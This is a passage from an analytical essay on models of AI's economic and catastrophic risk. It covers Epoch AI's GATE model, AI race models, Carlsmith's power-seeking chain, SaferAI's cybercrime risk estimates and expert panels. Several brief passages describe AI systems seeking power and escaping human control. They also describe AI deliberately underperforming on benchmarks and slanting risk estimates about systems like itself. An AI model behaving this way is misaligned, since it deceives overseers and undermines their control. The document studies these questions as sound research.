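f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log C − log(T/10^Δ)] ÷ Δ.

C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, and T is the amount of effective compute at which AI can do everything. Δ, which Epoch AI calls the FLOP gap, is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the start of automation and its end. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the logarithms are to base 10. Until C reaches T/10^Δ, the share stays at its starting value f₀.

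Suppose f₀ is 10%, T is 10³⁶ and Δ is 6. Automation then starts at 10³⁰ operations, and each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points, so a system with 10³³ operations can do 55% of tasks. If Δ is 3 instead, automation starts only at 10³³, and the same system can do 10% of them. Epoch AI took the idea of the gap from an earlier model by Tom Davidson. It acknowledges that the size of the gap is very uncertain and lets users choose from a wide range.

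C depends on training and on how long the system may work on each task:

C = largest training run × ι^(1/m).

Here ι is the largest permitted increase in computation per task, and m is the exchange rate between the two uses. If ι is 100 and m is 2, C is ten times the training run. If a task needs ten times as much training as the largest model received, running an AI on it costs 100 times the usual amount each time.

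Epoch AI then divides the computing power assigned to a task by the amount needed to match one human. The result is the number of "digital workers" on that task.

### From automated work to output and back

In the third module, world output Y is

Y = A × W^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ.

W is the combined work of people and AI, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A is all other technology, which stays constant. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so F has no effect and the exponent on W is 0.65.

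The tasks combine according to

W = (average of Wᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Wᵢ is the number of human and digital workers on task i. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, ρ is a negative number that measures how strongly scarce tasks hold back the rest. The default is −0.65, and users can choose anything from −0.2 to −5.

We can use the equations to check how much depends on ρ. Suppose AI takes over 30% of tasks and does them in unlimited amounts, while capital stays fixed. The table shows what output would be as a multiple of its old level.

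| Value of ρ | Displaced people move to other tasks | Displaced people stop working |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| −5 | 1.3 | 1.05 |

Over three years, a rise to 1.8 times the old level means growth of about 22% a year, while a rise to 1.05 times means less than 2% a year. The permitted settings therefore reproduce much of the dispute between people who expect explosive growth and economists who expect a modest boost, even when both accept that AI will do 30% of all work.

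Another weakness is that Epoch AI took the default from a review of studies on how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. That is a different quantity from how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Pindyck's complaint about the damage formula applies here too.

People consume part of the output and invest the rest in AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The first module then runs again with a larger budget.

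### A run of the model

The default run starts with world output of $110 trillion, 3.6 billion workers and a largest training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model immediately allocates about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, to AI. Epoch AI's launch post, also called *GATE* (2025), gives a figure of 20%. World output then grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them.

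Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, consider growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. When Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap on the model's website from 55% to 40%, the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. Benzell entered the highest computing requirement for full automation that the site allows, and world growth still reached 10% in 2030.

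Actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below $25 trillion. That figure is what a planner would spend to make people as well off as possible, so the gap alone does not refute the model. Potlogea and Ho admit that they can't identify the gap's main cause. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but that follows only if the model is right about the returns, which the skeptics dispute.

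### The planner and the add-ons

GATE has one decision-maker for the entire world. This planner chooses consumption, investment and the use of every chip to maximise the sum over all future years t of

e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η).

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth. β is the rate at which the future counts for less, 5% a year by default. η, set at 1.45, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A computer starts with a guess at the whole plan and keeps adjusting it until the total stops rising.

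By using a planner, Epoch AI avoided having to guess how the AI industry will be organised. Golub points out that sufficiently complete competitive markets would reach the same result, apart from the side effects of research. But a planner never trains the same model twice. Benzell would divide the training figures by five, because five leading laboratories duplicate each other's work, although he adds that this might delay progress by only a year because computing power grows so fast. He had also asked Epoch AI to let users set the saving rate, since governments influence it through their deficits, an effect that a single imaginary household doesn't capture.

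Two add-ons make the planner less perfect. One accounts for companies investing too little in research because its benefits spread to competitors. In this add-on, the planner always treats research as less productive than it is, for example a tenth as productive.

The other add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner starts out believing there is a 50% chance that automation will stall at 30% of tasks. When automation passes 30%, the planner drops that possibility and invests with confidence. Users can't simulate a world in which automation stalls, because Epoch AI requires the true path to reach 100%. Benzell objects that a scenario tool should allow for a future without a takeoff.

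Potlogea and Ho switched on both add-ons and assumed that displaced people never find other work. In that run, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation. The research add-on barely changed the first year's investment, but adding uncertainty lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%.

### Criticism from both sides

Epoch AI lists many of the model's limits itself. The model leaves out limits on the supply of training data, which could delay automation, particularly of physical work. It ranks tasks only by difficulty and doesn't account for the robots that AI would need to do a plumber's work but not a translator's. It also assumes that people never invent new tasks and that AI improves no technology except chips and algorithms. The second assumption probably makes the forecasts too low. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes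 the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and warns that the program sometimes fails to find the best plan.

Using one number for all AI progress also hides a possible limit on the size of training runs. Epoch AI cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Benzell gives the default for full automation as 10³⁶ effective operations. Even if software gains reach their 10,000-fold ceiling, that requires 10³² actual operations, which is above this range. Letting the AI work longer on each task could make up part of the difference.

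Economists object mainly to the third module. Benzell can't see how anyone would estimate a single ρ that covers both trimming a hedge and driving a bus. He suggests choosing a strongly negative value, because the few tasks that nothing can replace will hold back the economy even if most tasks are easy to replace. Golub objects that ρ never changes. AI might begin by doing routine work that makes experienced staff more valuable, and later manage the work itself and replace them. He also notes that companies ignore the dangers of AI as well as its wider benefits, so it isn't obvious that they do too little research.

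Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model for Epoch AI, thinks it is far too cautious. He says its assumptions effectively ignore AI that is faster or better than any human, which could speed up research or find quicker ways to build chip factories. He also says the model leaves out the computing power that companies use for research experiments, which he believes exceeds what they use for training or for useful work. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation, and he doubted that changing the settings could fix this.

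Potlogea and Ho take some comfort from being criticised from both sides, but the objections don't cancel out because they concern different modules. Greenblatt could be right that AI research will accelerate sharply while Benzell is right that the economy will respond slowly.

### A model of automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, has a model of the process that Greenblatt found missing. Its inputs include forecasts of computing power and the number of human researchers, as well as estimates of how good AI is at writing code and at choosing worthwhile experiments, which the team calls research taste. In the model, better AI speeds up research, which improves the AI further. The model estimates when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding, surpassing the best human AI researchers, and becoming superintelligent.

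The team sets the growth of computing power as an input, so its model doesn't show a richer economy buying more chips. GATE does, but its planner has to pay for research out of world output. Potlogea and Ho calculate that software in GATE could therefore become several orders of magnitude more efficient within a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year. The AI Futures Project thinks such rapid progress could happen inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changes much.

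The project's first model, from April 2025, partly extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected that the result depended largely on the assumption that each doubling of this length would take less time than the last. In December 2025 the team released a rebuilt model that put full automation of coding several years later, largely because the team now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. Since one group moved the date by several years by revising its own equations, the dates are uncertain by at least that much.

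### What a strategic module would contain

GATE users can limit the size of training runs or tax hardware, but they must choose these policies before the simulation starts. In a strategic module, governments and companies would react to events as they happened. A government might limit training after an accident, then lift the limit when a rival state catches up. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. In GATE's terms, a successful attack on data centres would be a sudden fall in one country's share of Q.

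*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

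Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team has two options:

- it can let the leader win, which it values at s × (1 − e);
- it can lower its own safety to just under s − d and win, which it values at about s − d.

The second option is better whenever s is greater than d/e, so the leader loses the race if its safety level exceeds d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, it can take every precaution and still win.

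More teams make the race more dangerous by shrinking the lead. If n teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the expected lead is 1/(n + 1). With enmity at its maximum of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This weakens the case for openness, although the model leaves out the possibility that openness would help rivals reach an agreement.

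A modeller could connect this race to GATE by calculating each team's capability from its computing power. Each team's level of safety would then determine how fast it progresses, and the risk of disaster would affect how much investors are willing to spend. The mathematics would be much harder, because the modeller would have to find a set of plans in which nobody gains by changing their own, instead of one planner's best plan. There may be several such sets. Security scholars would also have to put a number on enmity between countries such as the United States and China, which is at least as hard to measure as ρ.

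None of these models joins technology, economics and strategy. GATE connects technology to the economy but not to strategy. The AI Futures Project models research in detail but describes politics in a written scenario. *Racing to the Precipice* does not model the economy or how AI improves.

### Does a joined model reduce disagreement?

The reactions to GATE are a small test of whether joining the disciplines brings people's views closer together. Before discussing the paper, Benzell and Fradkin both put the chance that world growth would exceed 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Afterwards, Fradkin's estimate was barely higher, and Benzell said thinking the scenario through had made him slightly more doubtful. Greenblatt still expected much faster change than the model predicts. Potlogea and Ho now consider explosive growth plausible in a wider range of cases, but they had helped build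 the model.

These are only five people, and three of them said nothing precise enough to measure how far their views converged. Still, their reactions suggest that much of the disagreement became disagreement about the model's settings and equations. The range of settings was also in dispute, since Benzell couldn't make the model as pessimistic as he wanted and Greenblatt doubted that he could make it optimistic enough about the speed of AI progress.

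GATE helped locate the disagreement. Benzell concluded that he could accept a real chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years, but objected to how quickly the model turned it into economic growth. That objection is more useful to debate than whether AI is overhyped, because economists can look for evidence on how output responds as AI takes over particular tasks. Fradkin valued GATE mainly as a bridge between technologists and economists, because it makes the assumptions of both easier to see.

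Prices would provide an earlier test. If investors expected explosive growth, interest rates should rise well before it arrived, so researchers could start testing a model's interest rate forecasts within a few years. GATE has no markets, so it forecasts neither interest rates nor wages. It also doesn't forecast catastrophes, so the concerned and skeptical groups from 2023 could agree on every setting in it and still disagree just as much about the risk of extinction.

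## The case for risk models built from several fields' estimates

Risk modellers start with a catastrophe, work backwards through the steps that would have to come before it, and look for people who know about each step. A security researcher may know how often criminals get past a company's defences, even if she has no idea whether AI will ever seek power. If each specialist estimates the part they understand, the modeller can combine the results into an estimate that none of them could have made alone.

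Engineers have worked this way for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which American nuclear regulators published in 1975, divided a catastrophic accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. In aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. That rate is too low to measure directly, so engineers calculate it from the rates of smaller failures. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that AI needs the same combination of detailed scenarios and numerical estimates. Scenarios keep people from estimating only what is easy to measure, and numbers let a government weigh one danger against another. Like GATE, a risk model also helps people who disagree find the number or assumption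 they disagree about.

The comparison with reactors has limits. Reactor designers know what each part is for, and parts such as pumps and valves have failure records. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no blueprint of this kind, because training produces the system's internal workings.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems and humanity will permanently lose its long-term potential as a result. He broke this outcome into a chain of six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

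| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms people at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
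| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Changing either 40% figure to 80% would be enough to do that.

The premises require different kinds of knowledge. Computer scientists could estimate the first, economists the second, and scholars of security and politics the fifth, while the last is largely a question about values. But Carlsmith supplied every number himself, so his chain of premises shows where several fields could contribute without combining their judgments.

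He later published reviews by philosophers and AI researchers, many of whom gave their own probabilities for the premises. Several totals were within a few percentage points of his. The philosopher David Thorstad's was well below one in 100,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65% and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 75%. Multiplying the probabilities produces some of this spread. If one reviewer gives every premise 90% and another gives every premise 50%, their totals are 53% and 1.6%, so a less than twofold difference on each premise becomes a 34-fold difference in the total.

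Soares also objects to arguments that present disaster as a long list of things that must all happen. He argues that survival also requires many things to happen. If humanity has to succeed at six things and has an 80% chance at each, it survives only 26% of the time. Both calculations are valid, and a consistent person would reach the same answer from either. But people tend to avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%, so listing the steps towards disaster lowers their estimate of the risk, and listing the steps towards survival raises it.

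The choice of steps is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument as a similar but not identical set of claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

### A map of linked disputes

A chain has one path, but a single belief can matter at several points in the argument. Someone who thinks AI will improve in sudden jumps will expect advanced AI sooner and expect less time to correct mistakes. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to represent such links by expanding a diagram of disputed questions that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published in 2019. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues described the result in a 2022 report.

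The map's first module covers general beliefs about intelligence, including what the evolution of the human brain suggests about how easily AI could surpass people. It feeds into a module on the technical routes to AI that can do most human intellectual work, and into another on whether progress after that would be gradual or explosive. A further module covers whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own. The map then covers how much safety research could help, which depends partly on the time available. All of these feed into a final module on the ways people might lose control of AI.

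The team built the map in software that accepts probabilities, so users can enter their own beliefs and see what they imply for the final outcomes. The 2022 report did not provide an agreed set of numbers, which would be hard to produce. If a yes-or-no question depends on five others, an expert must give a separate probability for each of the 32 combinations of answers, many of which describe worlds that nobody has thought about. Experts may also reject the map itself. A researcher who thinks "intelligence" is too vague to have an explosive phase can't express that with a low number, because every probability in that module depends on the concept making sense.

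The project recorded which disputes depend on which others. This is more modest than a forecast, but it is useful to someone choosing what to study next.

### How the cybercrime models work

More recent modellers have chosen narrower harms with better data. SaferAI, a research organisation, developed a general method for this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

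They begin by choosing scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations. The modellers kept a few that seemed plausible, representative and likely to change because of AI. They then divided each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

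The chance of success is itself a chain of smaller steps. If an attacker needs every step, the model multiplies their probabilities. If either of two independent steps would do, it uses

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B).

If two independent steps each have a 30% chance of success, an attacker who needs both succeeds 9% of the time, and an attacker who needs only one succeeds 51% of the time.

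The next step is to set the baseline, which is the risk if AI gives attackers no meaningful help. The modellers based it on crime statistics, past cases and reports by security companies, and a specialist reviewed each scenario. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, the modellers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert could spot deliberately planted errors.

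The modellers link risk to AI capability using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They rank a benchmark's problems by difficulty and choose about five. For each one, experts estimate each factor, assuming that this is the hardest problem the attackers' AI can reliably solve. Anyone can then test a new AI system on the benchmark and look up the corresponding risk without asking the experts again.

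The modellers collect the estimates using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a form of structured expert elicitation. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The experts then see one another's answers and, unlike the panelists in Gordon and Helmer's study, discuss them directly, with the help of a facilitator. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a final estimate alone, and the modellers combine these estimates mathematically.

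Finally, a computer turns each expert's answers about each factor into a range of values, some more likely than others. It then simulates the scenario many times. On each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. Together, the runs show how likely the yearly damage is to exceed any given amount.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. Small changes in all four can have a large combined effect, since raising each by 20% doubles the total. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and present them mainly for other experts to criticise.

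### One step and two groups of experts

In an earlier pilot of the method, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked about a single step, how likely a criminal group is to succeed in producing working malicious software. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles whose difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The organisers split the experts into two groups, each with a mix of people from the public and private sectors. For each puzzle, the experts had 7.5 minutes to read and estimate alone, 5 minutes to discuss, and 2.5 minutes to revise.

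The table shows the average of the revised answers from the five experts who gave answers for all four of these puzzles, three in Group A and two in Group B.

| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

According to Group A, an AI that can solve the 244-minute puzzle multiplies the expected damage by 58/25, or 2.3, if everything else in the scenario stays the same. Group B puts the factor at only 1.3.

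Group A's average falls slightly at the third puzzle. One member found that puzzle tedious and thought the previous one, though quicker to solve, needed more creativity. Human solving time is therefore an imperfect measure of what an AI's success would show.

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. On the 244-minute puzzle, Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two members went from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. With so few people, this could easily be chance. Even so, an organiser with only one group would have reported close agreement on a number that depended on which group it was.

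The discussions at least showed why the groups disagreed. Group A thought many criminals have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought puzzles are neat and isolated while real operations are messy, so success on puzzles shows little about real operations. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

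### Missing routes and correlated steps

Carlsmith's chain, like the invented one for explosive growth, covers only one route, and he says it is one version of the worry among several. The nine cyber models cover a small part of their field, and the modellers chose scenarios partly because similar attacks had happened before, which favours familiar dangers over new ones. Statisticians can add a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm happens by some route nobody listed, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the method simple. They also warn that their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so the models probably understate harms in which a few rare disasters cause most of the damage.

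Correlated steps are a subtler problem. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and it isn't known whether the world is dangerous or safe. In a dangerous world each step is 90% likely, in a safe world each is 10% likely, and the two worlds are equally probable. Looked at separately, every step has a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5%, but the real answer is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%.

Multiplying the separate figures gives the wrong answer because the first step, if it happens, is evidence that the later ones will too. The second step is 82% likely once the first has happened, and the third is 89% likely once both have. Multiplying 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89 gives the right answer. Carlsmith therefore makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones. A specialist asked about the last step has to imagine a world in which all the earlier ones have gone wrong, and many will instead report how likely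 the step seems today.

Correlation can also work in the other direction. If AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, governments might impose strict controls, which would make Carlsmith's fifth premise less likely than it seems when considered alone.

The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. If one expert gives each of three steps a 90% chance and another gives each 10%, averaging their estimates for each step and then multiplying gives 12.5%, while multiplying each expert's estimates first and then averaging gives 36.5%. To avoid the error of averaging step by step, the cyber modellers draw every value in a simulated run from the same expert. But this works only if every expert estimates every step, which gives up the division of labour that made the method attractive. In the one cyber scenario that human experts worked through in full, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated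 everything from the number of criminals to the financial damage. If an economist had estimated the damage and a criminologist the number of attackers, no expert would have provided a complete set of values for the modellers to draw.

Touzet and colleagues note that most published work on AI risk pays too little attention to such dependencies. Modelling them takes a lot of work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45. Each correlation needs its own estimate, and the uncertainty this adds may outweigh the benefit. Linking every step to the same AI capabilities, as the cyber models do, accounts for part of the dependence with little extra work. It doesn't account for the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it becomes easier, which Murray and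 colleagues acknowledge leaving out.

### Few experts and little to check them against

The method needs people who understand both the harm and what AI systems can do, and few people do. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for the main cyber study, and nine agreed. One scenario required each of them to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then complete a second round. This can take up to a month of part-time work. Of the 20 people invited to the pilot, five gave usable answers to its harder puzzles. The organisers expect the shortage to be worse in biology, which has less in common with AI than cybersecurity does.

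As with other long-run forecasts, nobody can yet check the estimates of catastrophe against events. Jackson and colleagues report that even for ordinary cybercrime, sources disagree widely about the damage and seldom record whether AI played a part. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, researchers will also lose the chance to observe a baseline of what criminals could do without it.

Benchmarks also become outdated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of it in late 2025. Once AI systems can solve every problem, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and the experts have to start again with a harder one. Systems may also score below their actual ability, either because the testers didn't fully elicit it or because the systems held back. Such an error would lower every estimate in every model.

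### Replies from the 2026 workshop

Jackson and colleagues discussed these problems with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Malcolm Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent assessment of their method, but it describes the method's weaknesses openly.

The participants' main response to the routes to harm that models miss was to be careful about what a model is used for. They suggested that many current models give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that one defence prevents more harm than another, or that a single scenario is already worse than a regulator should accept, but it can't show that an AI system is safe to release.

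They also expected the field to need several models instead of one, as in climate science and the study of epidemics. Two teams might disagree tenfold about yearly damage and still rank three defences in the same order, and that ranking may be enough for a government deciding where to spend money. If the rankings differ too, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. This reply is persuasive as long as the models are independent. Models that rely on the same few experts and the same benchmark will tend to give similar results even when they are wrong.

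The workshop proposed validating parts of a model when nobody can check the whole. If a model implies that AI raises beginners' success at some task from 20% to 35%, researchers can run a randomised trial of that task and compare the results. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions before the trials take place. One of their models also predicts a large rise in a particular kind of extortion once AI can solve all of a second benchmark, and they think security companies would notice it. A failed prediction would be good evidence against the model, but a successful one would be weaker evidence in its favour because defences, criminals and AI systems all change at the same time.

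Other suggestions were more basic. Modellers can vary each input to see which ones change the result, and spend the experts' time on those. They can keep a list of every assumption and its evidence, and revise the model when an assumption fails instead of waiting for an annual review. These practices make a model easier to correct, but they can't show that it is accurate.

None of these replies helps much with Carlsmith's chain. Researchers can test whether AI helps a beginner with a technical task, but they can't run a trial in which humanity loses power, so his fifth premise would stay almost entirely a matter of judgment. They could gather evidence on his third premise by studying how hard it is to stop AI systems from seeking power.

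### Language models as the experts

These models need thousands of estimates from people to cover many scenarios. Workshop participants considered using superforecasters to partly replace domain experts, but doubted that general forecasting skill would carry over to questions about how a specific AI ability affects a specific technical step.

They were interested in using language models, as the organisers of simulated Delphi panels have done, but also uneasy about it. Murray and colleagues had already tried it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five detailed professional profiles and asked it for the same estimates as the human experts. Its probabilities were close to the experts', but for quantities such as the number of attackers, it often estimated that AI would add much less risk than they did. It was also more certain than the experts, especially about very capable AI, which is a reason for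 caution because evidence there is scarce and the experts were least sure.

Even close agreement with human estimates would prove little. In earlier tests, the simulated estimates closely matched those of one human group but not those of the other. Jackson and colleagues accept that such estimates can be consistent and point in a sensible direction, but say that nobody has shown them to be accurate. They want researchers to compare different language models on the same questions and to keep human specialists in charge.

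A language model that estimates the danger of AI is assessing systems much like itself, which is a problem human experts don't have. If it shares their blind spots, it will overlook the same risks, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and slant its answer. Policymakers may also distrust a model's estimates even when they are good, because a named specialist can be questioned about her reasons and has a reputation to lose.

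## The case for standing expert panels and agreed reports

A standing panel brings together experts from several fields to work on the same subject for years and publish reports under their names. An economist and a computer scientist who meet for one afternoon may spend it discovering that they mean different things by "automation". If they write a chapter together every year, they only need that conversation once. The members can also divide up a literature that nobody could read alone. A finance ministry that would dismiss a single researcher, whether alarmed or unconcerned, has less excuse to ignore a text that both have agreed on.

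Panels of this kind look for sentences that nearly all their members can accept, and they seldom give a joint probability. Delphi organisers, by contrast, measure how close the answers are. Agreeing on a sentence isn't aggregation, because nobody combines any numbers, and it needn't mean that the members' views have converged, since two people can accept the same sentence for opposite reasons.

### Panels run by AI researchers

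In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* names 25 participants, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman. According to AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, their task was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". They split into three groups, which covered long-term control, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

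The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that panelists were skeptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The group on long-term control suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. Some panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and estimate how likely one is, but the chairs don't say how many.

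The panel's record is mixed. It warned about malicious software that could learn about its victims, although its chairs knew of no such case at the time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) later cited evidence that state-associated groups were using AI tools in cyber operations. The panel did worse on the pace of progress in AI, the subject it knew best. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the members had seen no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later many AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computers had started to see and hear. Selman adds that researchers hadn't predicted the success of neural networks, and that many had moved away from them.

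The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, invited a broader mix of people to Puerto Rico in January 2015, including economists, lawyers and philosophers. The meeting led to an open letter, which thousands of people signed, and a research agenda on making AI safe and beneficial. At a second conference, at Asilomar in 2017, the institute kept only those principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. One of the 23 remaining principles was that, since there was no consensus on how capable AI could become, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits. This constrains skeptics more than people who expect very powerful AI, because there was no matching principle against assuming that the limits are far away.

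Horvitz had meanwhile decided that one year was too short for such questions. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a permanent programme at Stanford University. A standing committee with rotating members recruits a new study panel every five years and keeps a public archive. Horvitz proposed studying, among other questions, how well people had predicted advances in AI. Only a lasting body can study this for its own reports. The 2016 panel, chaired by Peter Stone, who had served on the 2009 panel, saw no imminent threat to humanity from AI. The 2021 panel paid more attention to harms that had already appeared, such as biased decisions and disinformation. The next report is due in 2026.

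AAAI returned to the subject in 2025 with a report on the future of AI research and a survey of 475 people. About 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Unlike the 2009 report, the survey shows how large the minority was. But most respondents were academics, and people at AI companies might have answered differently.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

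In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Ninety-six experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the first full *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025. The second edition, in February 2026, had more than 100 contributors. It concentrated on risks from the most capable systems and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright.

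More than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback. The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers, rather than the governments, write the text. They have full discretion over its content and make no policy recommendations.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, which includes senior researchers, civil society organisations, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anyone in these groups can object. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", and Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Bengio and colleagues do not mention a veto or a place where readers can find rejected objections. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental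 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments with the writers' replies.

The contributors hold different views. The senior advisers include Daron Acemoglu, who expects only a modest economic boost from AI, and Arvind Narayanan. Among the writers are Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor and Tom Davidson, whose earlier model influenced GATE. The report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. This probably helps such a varied group work together, but it also means that nobody can cite the report as evidence that Acemoglu and Davidson now agree.

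### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve for three years, to February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve as individuals and come from 37 countries. Most are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher, a physicist and the journalist Maria Ressa, who chairs it with Bengio.

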